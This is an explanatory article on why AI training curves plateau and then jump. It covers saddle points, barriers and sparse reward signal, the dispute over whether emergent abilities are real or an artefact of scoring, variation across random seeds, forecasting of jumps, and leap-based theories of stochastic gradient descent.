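# Whether training can cross gaps between capability plateaus in AI systems

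## What plateaus, gaps and landscapes are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often stop improving at some ability for a long time and then improve quickly. A plateau is a period of training, search or scaling in which a measured ability, or the system's error, hardly changes. A gap is whatever separates a plateau from the next higher level. A flat curve may mean that a system has reached its limit or that a rapid gain is close, and the curve alone does not show which. Telling the two apart requires knowing what kind of gap lies ahead and how the training method works. Evolutionary biologists study a related problem, in which a population can reach a fitter form only by passing through less fit ones.

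### How training works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights using examples. The adjustment requires a measure of error called the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close.

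The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, computes the gradient afresh and repeats. In symbols:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. One reason training stalls is that the weights change in proportion to the gradient under this formula, so they barely move where the gradient is close to zero.

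Calculating a gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of compute, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch, and draws a new one at each step. These estimates are noisy, so the weights jitter as they move toward lower loss.

Developers of large language models apply these methods in stages. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the network learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, and the result is a base model. Nearly every word of the training text supplies a correction. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded kind of attempt more likely. In mathematics and programming the reward is often verifiable, meaning a program checks the answer, for instance by running a test suite. A long attempt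 may then receive only a single number that marks it as right or wrong.

Population search does not need a gradient. It varies many candidates, which may be computer programs or sets of network weights, scores the variants and keeps the best. The forum post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes gradient descent as one moving point and an evolving population as a cloud of points around a small region. On that account, both methods use only local information about the space they search.

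### Landscapes and saddles

A loss landscape is a surface over the space of all possible weight settings, where the height at each point is the loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares gradient descent to a marble sliding down this surface towards a minimum, with so much friction that it never builds up speed. A fitness landscape is the same kind of surface over all possible genotypes or programs, with reproductive success or a search score as the height. Higher is better in a fitness landscape, so its valleys correspond to ridges in a loss landscape.

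The picture has two horizontal directions, while a real network has millions or billions, and intuitions from low-dimensional space are misleading for such surfaces, according to *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014). One such intuition concerns points where the slope is zero. On a hilly plain, about half of these points are peaks or the bottoms of hollows, and the rest are passes between hills. A pass is a saddle, a point of zero slope from which the height, here the loss, falls in some directions and rises in others. In many dimensions, the great majority of zero-slope points are typically saddles, because a minimum has to curve upwards in every direction at once, and this becomes less likely as the number of directions grows. For random surfaces, the probability shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to the work reviewed in *Identifying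 and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). The same paper adds that plateaus around saddles can slow training so much that they look like minima. A network's loss surface is not random, so this argument makes saddles a likely obstacle but doesn't show how often training runs into them.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. The loss x₁² − x₂² has a saddle point at the origin. With a step size of one quarter, each step of gradient descent halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. If a run starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.001, the loss falls quickly as x₁ shrinks, then stays near zero while x₂ is still tiny. It takes 18 steps for x₂ to reach 1, or 35 if x₂ starts at 0.000001. If x₂ starts at exactly zero, it never reaches 1.

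### Where plateaus appear

The word "plateau" describes curves at three different levels, and an explanation that holds at one of them need not hold at the others.

Within a single training run, the horizontal axis counts steps. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes training a small transformer, the network design behind most language models, to write out sums of neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. Between roughly steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, and then it dropped sharply. During the plateau, the model already got the first output right, which only requires copying a number, and its attention, the mechanism that determines which inputs an output draws on, was gradually shifting to the correct inputs.

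The choice of threshold partly determines when such a plateau begins and ends, and therefore its measured length. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a paper on an alternative way of computing weight updates, requires the smoothed loss to stay within 3% of a baseline for at least 50 steps. The baseline is the loss a model would get by giving the same answer to every input. The plateau ends when the loss first drops below 90% of the baseline.

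When ability is plotted against model size, each point on the curve is a separate, fully trained model. An ability may be absent at several sizes and then appear at the next. Farid mentions such cases and notes that part of the effect comes from how the tests are scored, which is separately disputed. Even where the jump is real, no single network has crossed a gap, because the larger model started from its own random weights in a landscape with more dimensions.

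For the field as a whole, the curve follows the best available system over years. People redesign the systems during that time, so a plateau may end because the method changed. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use. They also present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

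### Three kinds of gap

A flat region is a part of the landscape where the slope towards improvement is very weak. The standard example is the area around a saddle. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Maleknia and Sato, 2026) discusses one way small networks get there, in which two units come to do the same job and the network behaves like a smaller one. Identical units receive identical updates and can never separate, but a slight difference between them can grow. To cross a flat region, a method needs either enough steps to follow the weak slope or a way to amplify it. A little noise helps when the starting point lies exactly on the line that leads into the saddle.

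A barrier is a set of intermediate states that are worse than the starting point but lead to a better one. Gradient descent with small steps does not move into worse states, because each step lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. To get past a barrier, a method must tolerate a temporary increase in loss, jump over the worse states in one move, or go around them through another dimension. Noise can cause the temporary increase, but crossing may take a long time. Farid applies a formula from statistical physics in which the average waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the strength of the noise. The exponential factor is about 150 when that ratio is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Minibatch noise differs from the idealised noise in the formula, so these figures illustrate how steeply the waiting time rises and do not predict any training run.

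Missing signal means that no attempt or example yields feedback favouring the better solution. The landscape has neither a faint slope to follow nor a ridge to climb. Training longer on the same data does not help. New information is required, which can come from far more attempts, easier tasks, demonstrations, or a reward that also recognises partial progress.

All three can produce the same flat curve.

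### A four-digit lock

A combination lock illustrates the differences. It has four dials with ten digits each, so there are 10,000 possible codes. If the lock shows how many digits are correct, a person can find the code one dial at a time, turning each dial until the number goes up. This takes at most 10 tries per dial, or 40 in total. If the same lock shows only whether the full code is correct, the search takes up to 10,000 tries, or about 5,000 on average, because all wrong codes look the same.

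In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon used a bigger version of this example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search would need about fifty billion billion tries on average to open it. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

Some locks fall between these extremes and give credit only when a whole group of digits is right. The size of the group is the width of the gap, which is the number of things that have to be right together before anything improves. The table gives the largest number of tries needed to open each of two locks.

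| Digits that must be right together | Four-digit lock | Eight-digit lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | – | 100,000,000 |

Doubling the length of the lock only doubles the work if the width stays the same, but each extra digit of width multiplies the work within a group by ten. A long task with frequent credit can therefore take less work to learn than a short one with none. A stepping stone is an intermediate result that earns credit on its own and brings a harder result within reach. In the lock, it splits one wide gap into several narrow ones.

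The lock can also illustrate flat regions and barriers. In a flat region, the click is so faint that one has to test each position a hundred times to be sure of it. This turns 40 tries into 4,000, but the number of tries still grows only in proportion to the number of dials. At a barrier, changing either digit of a pair alone reduces the credit, and only changing both raises it. Someone who turns one dial at a time and keeps only improvements will never get past the barrier, but turning both dials together takes at most 100 tries for that pair.

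Simon cautioned that the safe example may overstate the saving, because it treats all combinations as equally probable, while problem solvers also draw on previous experience. This matters for language models because a base model does not guess evenly. If it picks each of the four correct digits with a probability of one half, independently of the others, it hits the full code once in 16 attempts on average, and a reward for the full code alone is no longer rare. At one chance in ten per digit, the average is 10,000 attempts. At one in a hundred, which is worse than blind guessing, it is 100 million. Whether the signal is missing depends on the model and the number of attempts as well as on the task.

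### Possible and affordable

Blind search can find the code to any combination lock if it has enough time. At one try per second, it can test all 10,000 codes of a four-digit lock in less than three hours. With twenty digits, and a lock that doesn't reveal when only some of them are right, it would need up to about three trillion years.

Two training methods can both be certain in theory to get past a series of saddles, while only one does so in a realistic time. A theorem established that gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes saddles that have a downward-curving direction, but it gave no limit on the number of steps. Du and colleagues later constructed a smooth surface on which the path passes close to one saddle per dimension. Each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor, so the total number of steps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.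 When the algorithm adds small random perturbations, each escape takes about the same time and the total grows only polynomially, like a fixed power of the number of dimensions. They designed the surface for a proof, and it does not show that real networks meet such a sequence of saddles.

The question "Can training cross this gap?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a starting point, a method and a budget of steps, examples or attempts. One can then ask how likely the method is to reach the next level within that budget, and how fast the necessary budget grows as the gap widens. If the lock gives credit for every correct digit, ten times the budget opens a lock ten times as long, whereas without partial credit it opens a lock only one digit longer.

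## When a sudden jump is real and when the score creates it

A curve of scores against model size can be flat and then steep for two reasons. The models may have gained the ability suddenly, or they may have improved steadily while the score stayed near zero. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which explanation fits large language models.

### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot against scale, the score stays close to the level of random guessing up to a certain point and then rises well above that level. Wei, Tay and colleagues measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, and collected examples from several model families.

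One example was an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA family showed a similar rise only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

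Another plateau that was easy to misread appeared on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues raised the main objection to their own claim, which is that gradual improvement can look abrupt if a long answer counts only when it matches the correct one exactly. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers fell with model size even among small models whose scores were flat. They considered exact-match scoring an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only picks one of a few options.

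### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a mathematical model. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right is

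full-answer score ≈ p^L

If an answer has L tokens and each is correct with probability p, the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. An exact-match score can describe the same outputs, but its curve looks very different.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in a 30-token answer, on average | Five-token answers entirely right | 30-token answers entirely right |
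|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 59% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 77% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 95% | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of errors, but if errors are independent, the share of 30-token answers that are entirely correct rises only from 0.1% to 4%. Raising accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 increases that share to 74%. The effect is much weaker for short answers.

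A small test set makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. On 100 questions, a model with 0.80 accuracy per token has about an 88% chance of getting every one wrong and scoring zero. It would need about 8,000 questions to get ten right on average. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, so the formula gives the general shape of the curve rather than exact scores.

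"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score creates sudden jumps, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The exact-match score rose sharply with model size on answers of four or five digits. On the same outputs, edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

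Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench. One is exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Under the second score, a model gets no credit for raising that probability until it exceeds the probability of every other option. On several multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose by scoring image networks with a sharp enough cut-off that gradual improvement looked like a sudden gain in ability.

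A jump that comes from the score can still matter to users. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a tool that succeeds 74% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 4%. But if accuracy per token was rising all along, pre-training never stalled and had no gap to cross. Under a verifiable reward, by contrast, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time would be rewarded on only about one 30-token attempt in 800.

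### Thresholds in the training loss

Some jumps remain even when the score is continuous. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and ran 12 tests on every copy.

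On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Results from models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a larger one that reached it sooner.

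So a model below the apparent threshold size may still have the capacity for the task, and more or better training data may get it past the plateau. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B can outperform the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering.

The loss threshold can be converted into a size. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly follows

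L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. An ability that appears at loss η therefore appears at a size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). If α were 0.1, halving the distance between the threshold and L∞ would require a model about a thousand times larger. A smooth fall in loss can thus lead to a long and expensive plateau in an ability.

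On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and the bend at 2.2 remained. They also used the Brier score, which improved before the threshold, as expected if the jump were an illusion. But part of that improvement requires no knowledge of the answers. A model that assigns 100% probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75. The first model can halve its error just by spreading its probability evenly. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so they had not learned anything useful about the answers.

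The evidence shows a bend, where a flat line starts to slope upwards, not a vertical leap. Du and colleagues used continuous measures for the two exams but scored the word problems only by exact match. The value 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, because losses on different text are not directly comparable.

A flat average may also come from opposite trends that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell, then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The overall score stayed flat while these trends offset each other, then rose sharply when performance on easy questions began its second rise. In such cases, the models change throughout the plateau, and scoring each difficulty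 group separately reveals the change.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a scaling curve does not show how much the result depends on the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit problems.

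At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that did poorly. As the models grew, more runs fell into the successful group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average over all seeds rose much more smoothly.

The following invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
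|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

No run in this example scores near 56%. The average rises steadily because the share of successful runs rises, even though each run either has the ability or lacks it.

Someone who trains only one model per size has a 42% chance of seeing the score jump from 5% to 90% between the second and third sizes. The score stays low in 28% of cases, stays high in 18%, and falls in the remaining 12%. The size at which the ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on chance, so training again from a new seed can sometimes cross a gap. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs give about a 65% chance of at least one success, although few developers could afford ten runs of their largest models.

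To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues instead measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously. The two groups remained. They also found that networks needed some minimum capacity. Single-layer networks never handled the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on sums of the training length. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded.

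Repeating full pre-training 80 times would cost too much for a large model, so for a more realistic test they randomly reset the top layers of models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained them further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above that level in every run. The split in the smaller model also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test put the probability of seeing it at below 0.1% if there were really only one group.

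However, the models that scored near zero were failing to produce an answer in the multiple-choice format, so this jump largely reflects whether models followed the format and is weak evidence about their knowledge of the subjects. Resetting the top layers of a trained model also differs from retraining it from scratch.

Averaging over many runs does not always smooth out a jump. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, using either the correct grammatical rule or a simpler word-order rule. When 10% of the training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, the average score across 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some runs still learned the grammatical rule while others learned the word-order rule. The average rose steeply because the probability that a run would apply the grammatical rule had itself changed quickly.

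### Attempts to predict jumps

Simple extrapolation works poorly for individual abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between scores and pre-training loss in only 18 of them (39%). Some of the others showed sudden breakthroughs, but some had scores that were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with scale, so an irregular curve is not necessarily a jump.

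Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a signal in models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher pre-training loss, that is, at an earlier stage, and that more fine-tuning examples move this point earlier still. They described each curve as a flat line followed by a slope:

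score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pre-training loss, B the score before the bend, A the steepness after it and E the loss at which the bend occurs. They measured how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, then extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model will gain the ability without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true point. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.1 changes the probability that a model gives to the correct next token by about 10% on average. Loss falls slowly with scale, so even this small error can mean a large difference in compute. In some cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. Stronger models had already succeeded on all four benchmarks, so Snell and colleagues could check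 their forecasts but did not predict an unknown jump.

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when very small models would learn to continue a sequence that had occurred earlier in their input. This ability depends on a component that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. When the component reached a set strength, Howe predicted that the ability would follow 825 to 1,125 steps later. The prediction was right in all 10 runs in one new setting and in 9 of 10 in another. The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, compared with 975 for the component.

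The same alarm went off in all ten networks that Howe trained on an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, though none of them could learn the ability. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the component and the ability, so a window of a fixed number of steps would not carry over from one learning rate to another. Howe then switched to a proportional rule, which was right in all five runs at another learning rate. These methods require knowing in advance which ability to look for and which component it depends on, and for most abilities of large models nobody knows the component.

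Poorly tuned small models can also mislead forecasters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many settings, such as different learning rates. They could not see a regular relationship between size and loss when they tried 4 settings per size, but trying 256 gave an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Comparing a badly tuned small model with an adequately tuned larger one could therefore exaggerate the gain from size. Lourie and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that better scoring methods remove some, but not all, irregular scaling.

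### A test for a real jump

A jump is real if it persists under a continuous measure, in single runs, while the test set and tools stay the same.

The continuous measure can be the probability of the correct answer or the loss on its tokens, compared with what a model without any knowledge would achieve. Otherwise, a model that merely becomes less confident can appear to be learning. If only right-or-wrong scores are available, a much larger test set and a logarithmic axis help. On that axis, a rise from 0.1% to 4% is easy to see, and an improvement that only looked abrupt appears as a gradual curve.

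Averaging over runs can hide a jump that every successful run makes, so it helps to plot each run separately. Ideally, each model size has several seeds, because a curve with one run per size can place the jump at the wrong size. Following saved copies of one model through training avoids comparing different networks.

Keeping the test fixed means keeping the same prompts, including their worked examples, the same number of answer options and the same software for the model to use. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared two studies that used CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Scores rose and fell irregularly in one study and improved smoothly in the other. The studies used different models and prompts, and one offered fewer answer options, which raises the score a model can get by guessing. For another test, one version of the evaluation software contained incorrect answer labels.

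GPT-3's jump in arithmetic fails the first condition, because it disappears when answers are scored by edit distance. The bend in MMLU at a loss of about 2.2 meets all three conditions, because it appears in the probability of the correct answer and in three separately trained models given the same test. It is unclear whether the bend in GSM8K is real, because no one has yet repeated the test with a continuous measure. For many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed, the published curves have only one model per size, so they cannot show whether another seed would have moved the jump.

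## How gradient descent leaves a plateau

Gradient descent can cross a nearly flat region on its own because the weak slope there leads to lower loss. How long this takes depends on how steep the slope is, how far along it the weights start, and how many parts of the solution the network has to find at once. In small networks, researchers can calculate this time and compare it with training runs.

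### Exponential growth near a saddle

Take a saddle with a single downhill direction, and let u be the distance that the weights have moved along it. As in the earlier example of x₁² − x₂², the slope is proportional to u, so the distance grows exponentially:

u(t) = ε · e^(λt)

Here ε is the component along the downhill direction at the start, and λ is the steepness of escape. The loss visibly falls once u reaches some size r. Solving for the time gives

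waiting time ≈ (1/λ) · ln(r/ε)

The table applies the formula with r = 1.

| Growth per step (λ) | Starting component (ε) | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 230 steps |
| 1% | 0.001 | 690 steps |
| 1% | 0.000001 | 1,380 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6,900 steps |

In this example, making the starting component a thousand times smaller only doubles the time on the plateau, while making the slope ten times weaker multiplies that time by ten.

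The loss curve looks flat for most of this time because the fall in loss is proportional to u². In the 690-step example, u reaches 0.1 after 460 steps, when the loss has fallen by only 1% of its total drop. The other 99% comes in the last 230 steps, although the weights follow the same rule throughout.

In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) worked out this growth for networks with one hidden layer. In their setting, a student network learns to reproduce the correct answers produced by a fixed teacher network. Every hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. Training first adjusts the size of the student's weights, which lowers the loss somewhat, and then the plateau begins. During the plateau, the main change is in the overlaps, which measure how closely the directions of the student's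 units match those of the teacher's. Each overlap grows exponentially and independently of the others.

Two random directions in a space of N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, so ε is about 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Because the wait depends only on the logarithm of ε, the number of training examples needed grows only slightly faster than N.

Widening the student hardly shortens the plateau. By the formula of Bocchi and colleagues, with 10,000 inputs and a teacher of three units, the average loss falls by 10% only about 7% sooner with 30 student units than with 3. The units do not speed up one another's learning, so extra ones only raise the chance that one of them starts with a larger overlap. Even this gain requires a learning rate that rises in proportion to the width. The complexity of the target matters much more, because the wait is roughly proportional to the number of units in the teacher.

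### Small initial weights in deep networks

The formula assumes that λ stays constant. Because the signal in a deep network passes through one layer after another, the gradient for each layer contains the product of the other layers' weights. If several layers start with very small weights, the gradient is tiny at first and increases only as the weights grow.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, illustrate this with a chain that has one weight per layer. Suppose m of the weights start at the same small value ε and the others stay at one. Each small weight w then grows approximately as

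dw/dt ≈ Γ · w^(m−1)

where Γ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the correct answers. With two small layers, this is the exponential growth described above, with Γ in place of λ. The next table gives the time until w reaches 0.1 when Γ is 1.

| Small layers (m) | Wait if ε = 0.01 | Wait if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

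Making the initial weights ten times smaller doubles the wait with two small layers, but makes it about a hundred times longer with four.

Rawal and DeWeese proved that networks with smooth nonlinear units follow the same pattern under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The number of layers that start small determines how the escape time depends on ε. Total depth and width change only a constant factor. To test the theory, they simulated networks with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other values. The simulated times were close to the predictions across 12 random starts.

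A plateau can come from the choice of initial weights even when the task is easy. Larger initial weights shorten the plateau, but they can also leave a wide network's internal features almost unchanged during training.

The theory requires Γ to be positive. Γ is the length of the sum of a set of vectors, one for each feature of the target. Two strong features can cancel if their vectors point in opposite directions, leaving the first stage of training with no direction to follow. If Γ is positive and the network has one output, all the features start growing together in fixed proportions. This explains a single plateau, but many training runs pass through several.

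### The leap of a target

Training can pass through several plateaus in a row when a network can learn the later parts of a target only after finding the earlier ones. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a way to predict how long each plateau lasts.

In their basic setting, every example has d inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target depends on only a few of them, labelled z₁, z₂ and so on. The network has to find out which inputs these are. If the target is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, knowing three of the four does not help at all, because the unknown fourth is equally likely to make the product +1 or −1. In the combination lock analogy, this is a group of four digits that earns credit only when all four are right.

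The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs that the network must identify at once. To calculate it, one writes the target as a sum of products, arranges the products in the most favourable order and counts how many new inputs each one adds:

Leap = minimum over all orders of the largest number of new inputs added by any product

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for a target of leap L, a network needs about

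d^max(L−1, 1)

steps of one-pass stochastic gradient descent, in which every step uses a fresh example. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures below show only orders of magnitude.

| Target | New inputs at each stage | Leap | Steps if d = 100 | Steps if d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 10² | 10³ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 10² | 10³ |
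| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |

With 100 inputs, learning z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone requires on the order of a million steps. Adding the stepping stone z₁z₂ to the target cuts this to the order of a hundred. Stepping stones help only if they break up the widest gap, as the last row shows. The first two products in that row's target are easy to learn, but the third still adds four inputs at once.

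The reason is the size of the signal at the start of training. For a product of k of the d inputs, the gradient initially has a correlation of about d^(−(k−1)/2) with the relevant inputs. For four inputs out of 100, this is about one thousandth. As a rule of thumb, detecting a signal that small against noise of size one takes about a million examples, which agrees with the formula. The product z₁z₂ gives a signal of about one tenth, which a hundred examples are enough to detect. Once the network has found z₁ and z₂, it again has to find only two inputs, z₃ and z₄, to complete the longer product.

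Methods with fixed features, which adjust only how they combine those features, need on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, with or without the stepping stone z₁z₂. The neural network's advantage comes from changing its features during the first stage.

Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a single run with 100 inputs and 300 hidden units. Their target was the sum of z₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs, so the successive products added four, four and five new inputs. The test error fell in stages, with plateaus between them. The network learned z₁ in roughly d steps, each of the next two products in roughly d³, and the last one in roughly d⁴. Without the shorter terms, the 14-input product would have a leap of 14, and the conjecture would give 10²⁶ steps. They also trained five-layer networks on a target of leap 3, and the plateaus became more distinct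 as they raised d from 50 to 400.

A small change in the target can remove a plateau. In another simulation by Abbe and colleagues, each input was 500 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the target depended on only one of them, z. Training got stuck on a plateau when the target was z³ − 3z, but not when they added z to make it z³ − 2z. Under a bell curve, z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with z, and adding z creates a correlation. For such inputs, the leap also counts powers, so the change lowers it from 3 to 1.

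### Proof and conjecture

The theorems cover only part of this. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer can learn certain sums of products in about d^(L−1) steps when the inputs come from a bell curve. Each product has to contain the previous one and add at least two inputs, as in z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. They also proved that a plateau exists for a single product. If training of the hidden layer stops somewhat too early in a narrow network, no choice of output weights can fit the target.

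The proof therefore covers both cases of the worked example for bell-curve inputs, provided d is large. However, it uses a modified training method. It trains the hidden layer first and the output layer afterwards, whereas ordinary training adjusts both at once, and it limits the size of the hidden weights.

The formula remains a conjecture for inputs of +1 and −1, other kinds of sums, deeper networks and ordinary training. It excludes a small set of special targets, because earlier work found some with leap 1 that networks do not learn at the expected speed. A matching lower limit applies to methods that learn only from noisy correlations. One-pass training is not strictly one of these methods, and reusing examples may reduce the number needed.

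The proof of successive plateaus covers only leaps that get larger during training, and it establishes shorter waits for smaller leaps only if the step size changes between stages. In the simulation with 14 relevant inputs, a constant step size was enough, and Abbe and colleagues do not yet know why.

The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant inputs, but combining them can still be hard once the network has found them. In a test with 50 inputs and a target of leap 1, a network with one hidden layer quickly found the three relevant inputs but then had difficulty fitting their products. A five-layer network reached a better fit sooner.

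### Features that improve before the loss falls

The weights change throughout a plateau, so examining the hidden layer directly may reveal progress that the loss does not show. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) used two measures to study this in networks with one hidden layer.

The first measure compares the input directions that most affect the network's output with the directions the target depends on. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the direction the network has recovered least well. For the second measure, Kumar froze the hidden layer, fitted new output weights to it and recorded the error. He used these weights only for this test, not in training.

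Kumar trained networks from 50 random starts on one target, which combines two inputs through a smooth gate. During the first 200 of 20,000 updates, the training loss stayed close to its starting value of 1, but the average alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 and the error after refitting the output weights fell from 0.829 to 0.455. The hidden layer already supported a much better predictor, but the network's own output weights had not yet adjusted to use it.

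When the initial weights are small, the network's output starts so close to zero that the hidden weights can turn towards the right directions without visibly changing the loss.

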